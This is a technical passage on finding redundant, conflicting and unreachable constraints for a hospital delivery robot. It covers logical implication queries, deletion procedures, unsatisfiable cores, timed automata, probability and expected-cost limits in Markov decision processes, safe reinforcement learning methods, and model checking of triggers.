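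In practice the runs would come from a simulator or from logs of an earlier policy. They would probably be less well chosen, but they only have to be consistent with the definitions. A recording can't refute an implication to C9, because no finite recording violates "eventually", so an engineer or a solver has to construct that run as a loop.

Comparing the variables that constraints mention quickly rules out more pairs. Suppose A and B have no variable in common and no definition links them. The earlier tests have shown that some run satisfies A and some run violates B. Taking the values of A's variables from the first run and B's from the second gives a run that satisfies A and violates B, so A doesn't imply B. C1 to C6 form one group because they all depend on speed, C5 and C6 through the definition of "stopped". C7 and C8 form a second group, and C9 and C10 each share no variables with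 any other constraint. That leaves 32 of the 90 pairs to test. If someone later defines "gives way" in terms of speed, C9 joins the first group.

These filters matter more for larger sets, since 300 constraints make 89,700 ordered pairs. Implication is also transitive, so if A implies B and B implies C, the engineer can skip the query from A to C. The results show which constraints are stronger than others, and this later helps the engineer decide which verification runs to skip.

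Constraints that imply each other, like C7 and C8, go into one group. Such groups can be common when requirements come from separate analyses. Chakraborty and colleagues started with 146 requirements derived from the hazards of the dressing robot and ended with 117 distinct formal ones. They split some requirements into several formulas, but found that others from different hazards expressed the same behaviour. The 34 requirements about the robot's capabilities and the authority that people keep over it reduced to 20 distinct formulas. Two researchers formalised the requirements over ten weeks and two experts checked every result, so people rather than a solver found these duplicates.

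The two-way test can also show whether a sentence is ambiguous. Hall and Eiers had a language model translate each of their 64 hemodialysis requirements several times, and a solver found that the translations of 12 requirements were not all equivalent. Translations of a temperature range, for example, can differ on whether the limits of 33°C and 40°C are themselves allowed. After the model reworded the 12 requirements using the solver's examples of these differences, the translations of each one were equivalent. It makes sense to resolve ambiguities before looking for redundancy, because a constraint may follow from the others under one reading and not under another.

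### Testing each constraint against all the rest

None of the pairwise tests flags C3, the manufacturer's limit of 1.2 m/s. Neither C1 nor C4 implies it alone, because C1 allows 1.3 m/s when nobody is near and C4 allows 1.3 m/s when a person is near. But C1 limits the speed to 0.5 m/s when a person is near, and C4 limits it to 1.0 m/s when nobody is. These two cases cover every moment, so C1 and C4 together imply C3.

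Barnat and colleagues found the same pattern in the aeroplane study. They assumed that the plane is on the ground only if its speed is at most 200 mph, and that its speed is above 200 mph whenever it isn't landing. A third assumption, that a plane that isn't landing is above the ground, follows from the first two together, but not from either one alone.

To find such cases, the engineer tests each constraint r against all the others in the set R. The query is D ∧ (R \ {r}) ∧ ¬r, and r is redundant if this is unsatisfiable. For 300 constraints, this takes 300 queries instead of the 89,700 needed to test every ordered pair, though each query is larger. The variable filter also reduces the work here, because r needs testing only against the constraints in its own group, as long as the whole set is consistent.

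If the query is satisfiable, the solver returns a run that violates r and nothing else. In the table, C1, C4, C6, C9 and C10 each have such a run, so the robot's set would be weaker without any one of them. The test flags the other five:

| Flagged | Follows from |
|---|---|
| C2 | C1 |
| C3 | C1 and C4 |
| C5 | C6 |
| C7 | C8 |
| C8 | C7 |

An engineer can delete only four of these five constraints, because C7 and C8 are each redundant only if the other remains. Deleting all five would allow the robot to carry drugs unlocked.

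### Deleting one constraint at a time

To avoid this mistake, the engineer deletes a redundant constraint as soon as a query finds it and runs the remaining queries on what is left. Belov, Janota and colleagues (2012), in *On Computing Minimal Equivalent Subformulas*, set out the procedure for propositional logic, and it works the same way here:

```
keep = {}
todo = all constraints
while todo is not empty:
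    take one constraint r out of todo
    if D ∧ keep ∧ todo ∧ ¬r is satisfiable:
        add r to keep
return keep
```

Checking the constraints in numerical order, the procedure keeps C1, deletes C2 and C3, keeps C4, deletes C5 and keeps C6. It deletes C7 because C8, which is still in the list, implies it. It then keeps C8 because C7 is no longer in the list, and also keeps C9 and C10. The result is C1, C4, C6, C8, C9 and C10.

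One pass is enough to produce an irredundant subset. The procedure deletes a constraint only if the remaining ones imply it, so what remains always implies the full original set. If the others didn't imply a constraint when the procedure tested it, they can't imply it later, when there are fewer of them. If a query times out, the engineer should keep the constraint. The final set may then contain some redundancy, but it still implies all the original constraints.

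The procedure can also reduce an inconsistent set to constraints that contradict each other. With the logistics manager's constraint L at the end of the list, it keeps only C3, "speed at most 1.2 m/s", and L, "speed at least 1.5 m/s". Because these two contradict each other, they logically imply every other constraint the parties asked for.

The order of the tests affects the result. In reverse order, the procedure keeps C7, the pharmacy's wording, and deletes C8, the regulator's. The order can also affect how many constraints remain. Suppose the constraints are a, b, and "a and b". If the procedure tests a first, it deletes a and then b, because "a and b" implies each of them, and one constraint remains. If it tests "a and b" first, it deletes that constraint, because a and b together imply it, and must then keep both a and b. The two irredundant subsets exclude exactly the same runs.

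This gives the engineer some control, because the constraints tested first are the most likely to be dropped. Testing C7 before C8 is enough to keep the regulator's wording. Whether to delete either one is a separate decision, since some parties want the duplication.

### How many irredundant subsets there are

Liberatore's *Redundancy in Logic I* studies irredundant subsets of propositional formulas written as sets of clauses, where a clause is a list of alternatives joined by "or". Every such set has at least one irredundant subset, and the number can grow exponentially. The robot's set has two, because of the choice between C7 and C8. Twenty independent pairs like that would give 2²⁰ irredundant subsets, more than a million.

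Liberatore sorts clauses by how many of these subsets contain them. *Necessary* clauses are in every irredundant subset, *useful* ones are in at least one, and *useless* ones are in none. For the robot, C1, C4, C6, C9 and C10 are necessary, C7 and C8 are useful but not necessary, and C2, C3 and C5 are useless. "Useless" refers only to what the set excludes, but Liberatore points out that a clause people keep repeating may be one they consider especially important.

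A constraint is necessary exactly when the others don't imply it, so testing each constraint against all the rest already finds the necessary ones. Liberatore also proves that a set has only one irredundant subset if and only if the necessary clauses together imply all the others. Both proofs carry over to temporal constraints because they don't depend on the special form of clauses.

These results suggest a way to organise the work:

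1. Test every constraint against all the rest. The unflagged ones are necessary.
2. Test each flagged constraint against the necessary ones alone. All the constraints that follow from them can go together, in any order.
3. Run the deletion procedure on the flagged constraints that are left, and let people choose the order.

For the robot, step 2 removes C2, C3 and C5, leaving only the choice between C7 and C8. Step 2 won't always find every useless constraint. If someone had added "at night, if the robot is carrying drugs, it is locked", C7 and C8 would each imply it, but the five necessary constraints wouldn't. The added constraint would remain until step 3, where it should come before C7 and C8 in the order.

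Finding the smallest irredundant subset is a harder problem than finding any irredundant subset. Liberatore's results for clauses are:

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is the set free of redundancy? | NP-complete |
| Is this clause in every irredundant subset? | NP-complete |
| Is this particular subset an irredundant equivalent of the set? | Dᵖ-complete |
| Is there only one irredundant subset? | Δ₂ᵖ[log n]-complete |
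| Is this clause in some irredundant subset? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is there an irredundant subset with at most k clauses? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

A Dᵖ problem combines an NP question with a coNP question, and a Δ₂ᵖ[log n] problem needs only a logarithmic number of solver calls. For a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, most theorists believe that no polynomial number of calls is enough in general. The program may have to guess a subset, check it with the solver, and try again. In full temporal logic, a single implication query is already PSPACE-complete. Searching for the smallest subset stays in the same class because the program can reuse its memory for each attempt, though it may still need exponentially many attempts. I doubt that finding the smallest subset is often worth the effort, since the deletion procedure needs only one query per constraint and lets the engineer choose which wording to keep.

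Belov and colleagues measured how well deletion works on large formulas. They took 300 problems from past competitions for propositional solvers, each with fewer than 100,000 clauses, and allowed 30 minutes per problem. The plain deletion procedure finished 144 of them. With *model rotation*, it finished 263. When the solver returns an example that violates exactly one clause, model rotation changes one value at a time, looking for an example that violates only a different clause. If it finds one, that clause is necessary too, and the program can skip the query for it. For the robot, suppose the program has deleted C2 and the solver has returned "nobody near, 1.1 m/s", which violates only C4. Changing "nobody near" to "person near" gives an example that violates only C1, so C1 is necessary.

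In about two thirds of these problems, 20% to 50% of the clauses were redundant, and the rest had a higher share. Programs generate most formulas of this kind, so the percentages are weak evidence about constraints that people write.

A solver that works on clauses may also turn one constraint into several clauses. The engineer wants to know whether they can remove the whole constraint, and removing only some of its clauses would leave a formula nobody asked for. *Generalizing Redundancy in Propositional Logic* (2012) extends the theory of redundancy from single clauses to groups, so a program can keep or remove a constraint's clauses together.

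### Explaining why a constraint is redundant

If the engineer tells a party that its constraint is redundant, the party will want to know which other constraints make it so. An unsatisfiable core can answer this. The query for C3 combines the other constraints with a violation of C3, and if it is unsatisfiable, the core names constraints that can't hold together with that violation. In the standard solver language, the engineer gives each assertion a name and asks for the core:

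```
(set-option :produce-unsat-cores true)
(declare-const speed Real)
(declare-const near Bool)
(assert (! (=> near (<= speed 0.5)) :named C1))
(assert (! (=> near (<= speed 0.8)) :named C2))
(assert (! (=> (not near) (<= speed 1.0)) :named C4))
(assert (! (> speed 1.2) :named C3_violated))
(check-sat)
(get-unsat-core)
```

The solver returns "unsat", followed by a list that might contain C1, C4 and the violation. The list could just as well contain C2 instead of C1, because the insurer's limit of 0.8 m/s, like the patients' limit, is enough with C4 to rule out the violation. But C2 is itself redundant, and if it is later deleted, the manufacturer's explanation will cite a constraint that no longer exists. The engineer should therefore compute the explanations last, using only the constraints that remain.

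Solvers don't always return the smallest possible core, and this one could include C1, C2 and C4. Removing members one at a time and repeating the query gets rid of any that aren't needed.

Hall and Eiers used cores this way in the hemodialysis audit. Besides the venous pressure requirement, they found a redundant requirement about fluid with conductivity outside the permitted range. Its core contains a requirement that conductivity stay between 12.5 and 16.0 mS/cm. Without the core, the engineer would have had to search 63 other requirements for the cause.

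A core explains only one verdict, so it can't serve as a list of what to keep. Belov and colleagues illustrate this with the clauses x₁, "x₁ or x₃", and x₂. The second is redundant, and the core for that verdict contains only x₁ and the violation of the second clause. The clause x₂ isn't in the core, but it has to stay because no other clause implies it. Likewise, C9 isn't part of the explanation for C3 but still has to stay.

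Belov and colleagues change the query so that the core does show which constraints to keep. They replace "r fails" with "at least one constraint in the original set fails". If no run satisfies the remaining constraints and makes this true, the constraints in the core imply the whole original set, and the program can remove everything outside the core at once. The long "or" can make these queries hard, so the program applies the method to chunks of the formula. Chunks of 4,000 clauses did better than chunks of 1,000 on some hard problems, and chunks of 8,000 were slower than chunks of 4,000. This is hardly necessary for a few hundred constraints, unless each query takes minutes.

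*Extracting Unsatisfiable Cores for LTL via Temporal Resolution* (Schuppan, 2015) identifies which parts of temporal logic constraints conflict. In its example, three grants must follow every request, no two grants may come in a row, and no grant may follow a cancellation until there is a signal to go. A request can never happen, because the second grant already breaks the rule against consecutive grants. The earlier tools that Schuppan compares with his own return whole constraints, so their core would include all three grants. His core leaves out the third grant as well as the rule about cancellations.

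This also helps with the redundant constraint itself. Suppose a party asks that, after an alarm, the robot stop within 10 seconds or sound its horn. C6 implies this, and the proof doesn't use the part about the horn. The party may have expected the robot to sound its horn, and the engineer can now tell them that the other constraints never require it.

A constraint may be redundant for several independent reasons, as C3 is. Barnat and colleagues tried to find them all by listing every minimal consistent subset that implies each constraint. With n constraints, there are n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations to consider, or 5,120 for n = 10. On randomly generated formulas, skipping combinations whose answer was already known reduced the number of checks to less than a tenth on average. The method was still slow on requirements from the aerospace company Honeywell. One set of ten took 74 seconds to check for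 consistency and 9,460 seconds (more than two and a half hours) to check for redundancy. For another set of ten, with more complicated formulas, the consistency check alone took over 58 hours, and the redundancy check took too long to include. Listing every reason is sensible for a handful of disputed constraints, but not for three hundred.

### Hundreds of requirements with deadlines

Henkel and colleagues check only whether each requirement is redundant, in sets of up to 763 requirements. Most of these requirements come from the car industry, and many include deadlines.

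They represent each requirement as a *timed automaton*, a diagram of states with clocks, which accepts exactly the runs that the requirement permits. The automaton for C6 would have one state for when no alarm is pending and a waiting state for when the alarm has sounded but the robot is still moving. A clock starts when the automaton enters the waiting state, and the robot has to stop before the clock passes 5 seconds.

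A redundancy test also needs the runs that violate the requirement. Henkel and colleagues get these by modifying the requirement's automaton. The usual method is to negate the formula and build an automaton from the result, but the logic behind their requirements language isn't closed under negation, so the negated formula may have no automaton of this type. To modify the automaton, they add a *sink state*, which a run enters when it violates the requirement and the original automaton has no move left. The run then stays there. They make the sink the only accepting state, so the new automaton accepts the violating runs. This works because the automata are deterministic, so each run follows only one path and can't end up both inside and outside the sink.

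Strict deadlines need an extra step. If a signal must stay on for *less than* 5 seconds, the original automaton has to leave its state before the clock reaches 5, so it can never reach the sink. Henkel and colleagues let the clock reach exactly 5 but count the state as non-accepting at that instant.

The method covers only requirements whose violation shows up after a finite time, such as C5 and C6, which have deadlines. C9 has no deadline, only "eventually gives way", so an engineer would have to test it with a model checker for ordinary temporal logic instead.

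All the automata then run side by side in a single program. At each step the program picks a duration and new values for the variables, advances every clock, and moves every automaton. One query per requirement checks whether the program can reach a point where that requirement's automaton is in its sink and all the others are still accepting. The requirement is redundant exactly when no such point is reachable, because reaching one means that some run violates that requirement alone. C5 is redundant because any run that has broken the 10-second deadline broke the 5-second one earlier, but C6 is not, because the robot may stop after 7 seconds. The program contains each automaton only once, and only the condition changes from query to query.

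Henkel and colleagues ran this on an ordinary six-core processor, with a limit of 15 minutes per query and 24 hours per set. In the nine sets with fewer than 100 requirements, they found 12 redundant requirements out of 505. Three queries timed out, and no set took more than 40 minutes. The results for larger sets follow.

| Set | Requirements | Redundant | Not redundant | Undecided | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
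| dev-06 | 100 | 0 | 99 | 1 | 21.6 |
| dev-d | 105 | 0 | 105 | 0 | 28.4 |
| dev-07 | 107 | 0 | 107 | 0 | 3.5 |
| dev-e | 115 | 0 | 115 | 0 | 35.6 |
| dev-f | 146 | 34 | 112 | 0 | 32.9 |
| dev-h | 254 | 11 | 238 | 5 | 256.8 |
| dev-08 | 263 | 7 | 235 | 21 | 375.5 |
| dev-09 | 407 | 4 | 396 | 7 | 464.1 |
| dev-10 | 699 | 7 | 684 | 8 | 819.2 |
| dev-i | 368 | 37 | 78 | 253 | 1,440 (limit) |
| dev-k | 763 | 55 | 437 | 271 | 1,440 (limit) |
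| dev-i, 5 min per query | 368 | 35 | 141 | 192 | 1,318.7 |
| dev-j, 5 min per query | 703 | 5 | 609 | 89 | 1,034.7 |
| dev-k, 5 min per query | 763 | 34 | 612 | 117 | 1,296.0 |

The share of redundant requirements ranges from none in several sets to 23% in dev-f. It took 819 minutes of computing to find 7 redundant requirements among the 699 in dev-10. These rates are mostly well below the share of copied text that Juergens and colleagues found. Henkel and colleagues suggest that people had already removed the obvious duplicates while formalising the requirements, and that specifications for safety functions may have contained fewer from the start. A set of constraints from parties who never consulted each other could easily contain more redundancy.

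The number of requirements is a poor predictor of how long the analysis takes. The 263 requirements of dev-08 took more than a hundred times as long as the 107 of dev-07. At 15 minutes each, the 21 timeouts in dev-08 would account for 315 of its 375 minutes. In dev-i, 68 queries timed out and 185 had not started when the 24 hours ended. Henkel and colleagues attribute this to the complicated form of most requirements and to system-wide clocks, which force the analysis to consider unusually long runs.

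Lowering the limit to 5 minutes let the analysis attempt every requirement in the largest sets. For dev-k, it settled 646 requirements instead of 492, but found only 34 redundant ones instead of 55. The program needs only one counterexample to show that a requirement isn't redundant, but it has to rule out every possible counterexample to show that it is, and at least 21 of those proofs evidently took longer than 5 minutes. A short limit is a good way to start, as long as the engineer draws no conclusion about the undecided requirements and gives them more time later.

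The counts of redundant requirements are upper limits on how many can be deleted together. If the 34 in dev-f were 17 pairs of duplicates, only 17 could be deleted. Similarly, if three requirements state that a equals b, b equals c, and a equals c, each follows from the other two, so the test flags all three, but only one can be deleted without losing anything. In a ring of 34 such equalities, the test would flag all 34, but still only one could be deleted. An engineer would have to run the deletion procedure on dev-f's 34 to find out how many can go. The automata could stay as they are, since a query can leave a deleted requirement out of its condition.

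The analysis also doesn't explain why a requirement is redundant. Henkel and colleagues write that this makes findings time-consuming to investigate, and in 2024 they planned to extract the reasons automatically. Their requirements editor now starts the analysis automatically, for example overnight, and labels each affected requirement with the tool's output. As Hauff, Henkel and colleagues describe in *Hanfor* (2025), the person who formalised the requirement then decides whether the finding is real, the formula needs changing, or the finding is only a by-product of how they wrote the formula. A supervisor reviews that decision before the customer sees it.

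## Limits on probabilities and expected costs

The deletion procedure reduced the robot's ten constraints to six, and a policy that never violates those six also satisfies the other four. Learned policies rarely meet that standard. A more common requirement is a limit, such as "at most 1% of runs violate C1" or "the expected cost is at most d", and some of the implications then weaken. The world model must also include probabilities, because a list of what people might do can't determine how often a run goes wrong.

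### When one constraint implies another

C1 (at most 0.5 m/s near a person) implies C2 (at most 0.8 m/s), so every run that violates C2 also violates C1. For any policy and world model, if at most 1% of runs violate C1, then at most 1% violate C2. By the same argument, a limit on the share of runs that violate C6 also holds for C5, and a limit for either C7 or C8 holds for the other.

But the implied constraint is redundant only if its limit is no stricter than the limit on the constraint that implies it. Suppose the insurer wants at most 0.2% of runs to violate C2. A policy that passes people at 0.9 m/s in 1% of runs meets the patients' limit on C1 but breaks the insurer's limit on C2. An engineer who deleted C2 before the parties chose their percentages would have to put it back.

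### When two constraints imply a third

C3, the manufacturer's limit of 1.2 m/s, follows from C1 and C4 together, so a run that violates C3 must violate C1 or C4. The probability that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, which is known as the *union bound*. With a 1% limit on each of C1 and C4, this gives:

P(C3 violated) ≤ P(C1 violated) + P(C4 violated) ≤ 1% + 1% = 2%

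A policy can reach 2% if the two kinds of violation happen in different runs:

| Runs per 100 | What the robot does | Violates |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | keeps to every constraint | nothing |
| 1 | passes a person at 1.3 m/s | C1, C2, C3 |
| 1 | drives at 1.3 m/s with nobody near | C3, C4 |

The policy violates C1 and C4 in at most 1% of runs each, but it violates C3 in 2%. A 1% limit on C3 would exclude this policy, so that limit isn't redundant.

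The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Suppes with the general result that a conclusion's uncertainty can't exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. If the premises are consistent and the conclusion needs all of them, some assignment of probabilities reaches that sum. If a constraint needs twenty others to imply it, and each has at most a 1% chance of being violated, the guaranteed limit on its own chance of violation is only 20%.

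Unneeded premises loosen the bound. An explanation of C3 that lists C1, C2 and C4 gives a bound of 3% instead of 2%. The choice of explanation matters too. C2 and C4 also imply C3, and with the insurer's 0.2% limit on C2, they give a bound of 1.2%, which is tighter than the bound from C1 and C4.

Combining several explanations can give a tighter bound than any single one. Suppose three constraints each require a different one of a robot's three brakes to work, and each is violated with probability at most 1%. A fourth constraint requires at least two working brakes. Any two of the first three constraints imply the fourth, so the fourth is violated with probability at most 2%. Any run that violates the fourth also violates at least two of the first three, which tightens the bound to half the sum of their three limits, or 1.5%. The encyclopedia gives a weighted version of Suppes's result that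 covers such cases.

There are two ways to restore the 1% guarantee for C3. One is to choose limits for C1 and C4 that add up to at most 1%, such as 0.5% each. The other is to set a joint limit, under which at most 1% of runs violate C1 or C4. The joint limit is easier to meet because a run that violates both counts only once.

A joint limit on the six constraints that remained after deletion also covers the original ten. If at most 1% of runs violate one or more of the six, at most 1% violate one or more of the ten. The drawback is that the parties then share a single limit, and violations of C1 alone could account for the full 1%, which the patients might reasonably object to.

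### Testing a probability limit in one world model

The 2% case assumes that some policy can produce that mixture of runs, but in a particular hospital, perhaps none can. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives an exact test for whether any policy in a *Markov decision process* meets a given combination of probability limits on temporal formulas. A Markov decision process is a world model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action.

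For C3, the engineer asks whether any policy violates C1 in at most 1% of runs, C4 in at most 1%, and C3 in more than 1%. If none does, the 1% limit on C3 is redundant in that world model. This check takes time polynomial in the size of the model but doubly exponential in the length of the formulas.

The test covers policies that act at random and policies with memory. A network that sees only the current state is a special case, so a negative answer also applies to it, but a positive answer may depend on a policy that the network can't represent.

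Etessami and colleagues reduce the problem to a *linear program*, which maximises a linear quantity under linear limits. Its variables describe how often the policy takes each action in each state. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) likewise expresses the probability of satisfying a temporal formula as a linear function of these frequencies. Expected costs are also linear functions of these frequencies.

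### The test for expected costs

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds one or more costs to each state and action, and limits the expected total of each cost. A cost might be the number of seconds the robot blocks a lift. According to *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026), most methods for training policies under safety constraints use such limits.

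A limit on expected cost differs from a limit on the share of bad runs. If 1% of runs violate C1 for 500 seconds each, the expected cost is 5 seconds. If the same 1% violate it for one second each, the expected cost is 0.01 seconds.

The *occupancy measure* x(s,a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s. The expected total of a cost c is c·x, the sum of c(s,a)·x(s,a) over all states and actions, so each limit has the linear form c·x ≤ d.

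Not every choice of x corresponds to a policy, because a robot can't leave a room more often than it has been in it. The *flow equations* express this for every state s′:

Σₐ x(s′,a) = β(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′|s,a) x(s,a)

Here β(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight, so x becomes a weighted count. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) explains that these equations ensure that some policy produces x. To recover the policy, the engineer divides x(s,a) by the sum of x over all actions in state s.

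To test limit k, the engineer solves this linear program:

```
maximise    c_k · x
subject to  x ≥ 0
            the flow equations
            c_i · x ≤ d_i   for every other limit i
```

Limit k is redundant exactly when the maximum is at most d_k. If the maximum is higher, the solution describes a policy that breaks only limit k.

As with logical constraints, the engineer first checks that the limits are consistent and then deletes redundant limits one at a time. Khanna (2026), in *Accelerating Fourier–Motzkin elimination*, warns that some solvers report an unbounded problem as infeasible. If the maximum is unbounded, the limit being tested is not redundant, so a program should check the solver's status as well as the number it returns.

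Redundant limits can also make an optimal policy look more complicated than it is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that with K limits, an optimal policy needs to mix at most K + 1 deterministic policies. Removing redundant limits lowers this bound without changing which policies are allowed.

### Limits of 6 and 4 on a sum of two costs

Suppose the robot can reach the wards by lift or through a fire door. Cost 1 is the expected number of minutes per shift that it blocks the lift, with a limit of 2. Cost 2 is the same for the fire door, with a limit of 3. Cost 3 is the sum of the two.

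The limits on costs 1 and 2 add up to 5, so cost 3 is at most 5 and a limit of 6 on it is redundant in any hospital. They don't imply a limit of 4, because a policy could block the lift for 2 minutes and the door for 3.

The flow equations can change the result for 4. Suppose the robot makes ten trips per shift, x₁ by lift and x₂ through the door, so x₁ + x₂ = 10. Each lift trip blocks the lift for 0.25 minutes, and each door trip blocks the door for 0.5 minutes. Then:

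cost 3 = 0.25x₁ + 0.5x₂ = 2.5 + 0.25x₂

The limit on cost 2 allows at most six door trips. Cost 3 is therefore at most 4, so a limit of 4 on it is redundant in this hospital. If the hospital adds an eleventh trip, the maximum rises to 4.25 and the limit is no longer redundant. An engineer who deletes a limit because it is redundant in a particular world model should record that model and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

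Solving the linear program also shows why a limit is redundant. By Farkas's theorem, a limit follows from a consistent set of linear limits exactly when non-negative multiples of them add up to that limit or a stronger one. For the limit of 6, the limits on cost 1 and cost 2 are each multiplied by 1. Solvers return these multipliers, which identify the limits that imply the redundant one, much as an unsatisfiable core identifies the logical constraints that conflict.

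Multipliers also give a test that needs no world model. If cost 3 is at most a weighted sum of the other costs in every state and action, and the same weighted sum of their limits is at most the limit on cost 3, then the limit on cost 3 is redundant under any world model. The test is useful when there are too many states to list, but it misses limits that are redundant only because of the flow equations.

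### Costs estimated from samples

Engineers often know expected costs only from recorded runs. If cost 3 is defined as the sum of costs 1 and 2, sampling error can't affect whether the limits on costs 1 and 2 imply the limit on cost 3, but it leaves some doubt about whether the policy meets the first two limits. Suppose the measured averages are 2 and 3 minutes, each accurate to within 0.2 minutes. The true total could be as high as 5.4 minutes, which is within a limit of 6 but exceeds a limit of 5.

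*Polynomial algorithm for the disjoint bilinear programming problem with an acute-angled polytope* (2025) has terms for this difference. The limit of 6 is *strongly redundant* because it would stay redundant after a slight tightening. The limit of 5 is *weakly redundant* because any tightening would exclude some policies that the other limits allow. Even a tiny estimation error can mean that a limit judged weakly redundant is not redundant at all, so it is safer to keep such limits.

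The costs of individual actions and the transition probabilities may be estimates as well. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) studies a learner that has to meet every expected-cost limit while it is still estimating both. The learner subtracts an error margin from each estimated cost to find policies that might meet the limits, and adds the margin to decide whether a policy is safe enough to run. When it isn't sure, it sometimes runs a policy already known to be safe instead.

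The redundancy test can use the same margins. The engineer adds the margin to the cost being maximised, subtracts it from the costs in the other limits, and lets the transition probabilities vary within their own margins. If all the true values lie within their margins, any policy that meets the other limits also meets these looser versions, so the limit is redundant if the maximum still doesn't exceed d_k. By the union bound, 300 separate margins all hold with at least 99% probability if each fails with probability at most 1 in 30,000.

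For probability limits, it is often simpler to check C3 directly than to infer its limit from C1 and C4. If 299 independent runs contain no violation of C3, the engineer can be 95% confident that at most 1% of runs violate it. Inferring the same limit from limits of 0.5% each on C1 and C4 would require 598 runs without a violation of either. The same recordings can be used to check all three constraints.

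### Redundant and conflicting constraints during training

Safe reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to earn reward while keeping its costs within limits. Many methods give each cost a weight that rises while the policy exceeds that cost's limit. Each update follows the gradient of the reward minus the weighted gradients of the costs. If a constraint appears twice, the update subtracts its weighted gradient twice, which can make the policy needlessly cautious.

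*Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls two constraints redundant if their cost gradients point in nearly the same direction for the current policy, and conflicting if they point in nearly opposite directions. Redundant constraints in this sense need not imply each other. In the paper's tasks, a limit on top speed and a rule against crossing a boundary are likely to count as redundant because fast robots tend to overshoot. But a slow robot can also cross the boundary, so an engineer still has to verify both constraints. A minimum and a maximum speed can conflict in this sense even though a robot moving at a speed between them satisfies both.

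Their method, GradS, shuffles the constraints before each update. It goes through them and skips any whose gradient is too similar or too opposed to one it has already kept. It then picks one of the kept gradients at random, scales it by the share of constraints kept, and uses it for the update. A skipped constraint can return at the next update.

Yao and colleagues compared GradS with three other ways of combining gradients, using four training algorithms, five random seeds and 20 test episodes per seed. The averages for a simulated drone that earns reward by flying in a circle, with a boundary and a top speed, were:

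| Gradients used | Reward | Worst cost, as a multiple of its limit |
|---|---|---|
| All constraints | 230 | 0.84 |
| One at random | 425 | 2.21 |
| The most violated | 242 | 0.84 |
| GradS | 367 | 0.92 |

GradS earned about 60% more reward than using all the gradients and stayed within the limits on average. The results were less clear for a rolling ball with the same two kinds of constraint. GradS earned a reward of 250, compared with 238 for using all the gradients, but on average it exceeded a limit by 10%, compared with 3%. GradS did much better when Yao and colleagues added a minimum speed, which conflicts with the maximum. It earned 293 with a worst cost of 0.77 times its limit, while using all the gradients earned 164 with a worst cost of 1.68 times its limit.

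Lim and Yoo (2026), in *LOCU*, tested logically redundant constraints. They trained a simulated two-legged robot, Cassie, to reach a goal under six constraints, and then added two looser versions of each, such as tilt thresholds of 20° and 25° alongside the original 15°. The robot earned about as much reward with 18 constraints as with six, and still satisfied all of them at the end of training.

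Before each update, LOCU leaves out constraints that a step of the permitted size can't violate, according to a linear approximation. This screening left an average of 9.5 of the 18 constraints in the first fifth of training and 4.9 in the last fifth. LOCU then groups the remaining constraints whose gradients are nearly parallel and uses one from each group to set up the calculation, but still enforces every constraint in the group. When Lim and Yoo removed the screening, the grouping and the step that makes the gradients perpendicular, some training runs ended with less than half the reward.

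The additional constraints took little computing time once the program handled them in parallel. In a task where a simulated robot moves in a circle, going from 6 to 15 constraints lengthened LOCU's training from 10 minutes 19 seconds to 10 minutes 44 seconds. On a similar task, an earlier version that handled constraints one at a time took 17 minutes with two constraints and 25 minutes with nine.

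## Finding constraints whose trigger no policy can reach

A constraint can rule out many runs in principle but none that the world model allows. If the model contains no situation in which the constraint applies, every policy satisfies it, including one trained without it. Testing for this requires the world model but no policy, so an engineer can do it before training starts.

### Leaving the policy free

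The engineer leaves the robot's choice of actions open and uses a model checker to test whether any sequence of actions and events makes the trigger true. The model checker starts from the initial states and adds every state that some action and some event can lead to in one step. It repeats this until it finds no new states. If the trigger is false in every state found, no policy can make it true.

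The result covers every policy, including policies that remember the past or act at random, because a policy can only choose among the actions that the model allows. Every run of a policy is therefore also a run of the free model. If the model gives probabilities, the engineer only needs to know which are zero.

If the trigger is reachable, the model checker returns a run that reaches it. The run doesn't show that the trained policy will ever trigger the constraint, because the policy may never take those actions and the run may depend on events that no policy can force. Checking a particular policy requires a separate test.

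Nine of the robot's ten remaining constraints have a trigger. It's worth testing all nine, including those that the deletion procedure removed, because logically equivalent constraints can have different triggers. C7 and C8 are equivalent, but C7 is triggered when the robot is carrying drugs and C8 when it is unlocked. In a model where nobody unlocks the robot, the trigger of C8 is unreachable. An engineer who had kept only C8 might conclude that the rule about drugs never applies, even though the robot carries drugs every day. Testing all nine takes little more work than testing one, since a single search of the model can check every trigger.

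In the hospital's model, eight of the nine triggers are reachable. The exception is C9, which requires the robot to give way eventually when a wheelchair is at the lift.

### The missing wheelchair

The engineers took the model's list of objects from the robot's perception vocabulary, the classes of object that its camera software can report. There is no wheelchair class. C9 still needs a variable for a wheelchair at the lift, so someone set it to false to make the model load. In NuSMV, the relevant lines might be:

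```
MODULE main
VAR
  object_at_lift : {nothing, person, bed, trolley};
  action         : {wait, forward, back};   -- left free
DEFINE
  wheelchair_at_lift := FALSE;              -- no such class
LTLSPEC G !wheelchair_at_lift
```

The last line specifies that there is never a wheelchair at the lift. NuSMV reports that this is true, so C9 passes for every policy, including one that drives into the lift whenever the doors open.

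No policy can violate C9 in this model, but people in wheelchairs do use the hospital's lifts. The fault is in the model, so the engineer should repair it rather than delete C9.

Simply adding "wheelchair" to the camera's classes would make the trigger reachable, but the model would then describe a better camera than the robot has. The repair should separate what is at the lift from what the camera reports:

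```
MODULE main
VAR
  object_at_lift : {nothing, person, bed, trolley, wheelchair};
  camera_report  : {nothing, person, bed, trolley};
  action         : {wait, forward, back};
DEFINE
  wheelchair_at_lift := (object_at_lift = wheelchair);
INVAR
  object_at_lift != wheelchair -> camera_report = object_at_lift;
LTLSPEC G !wheelchair_at_lift
```

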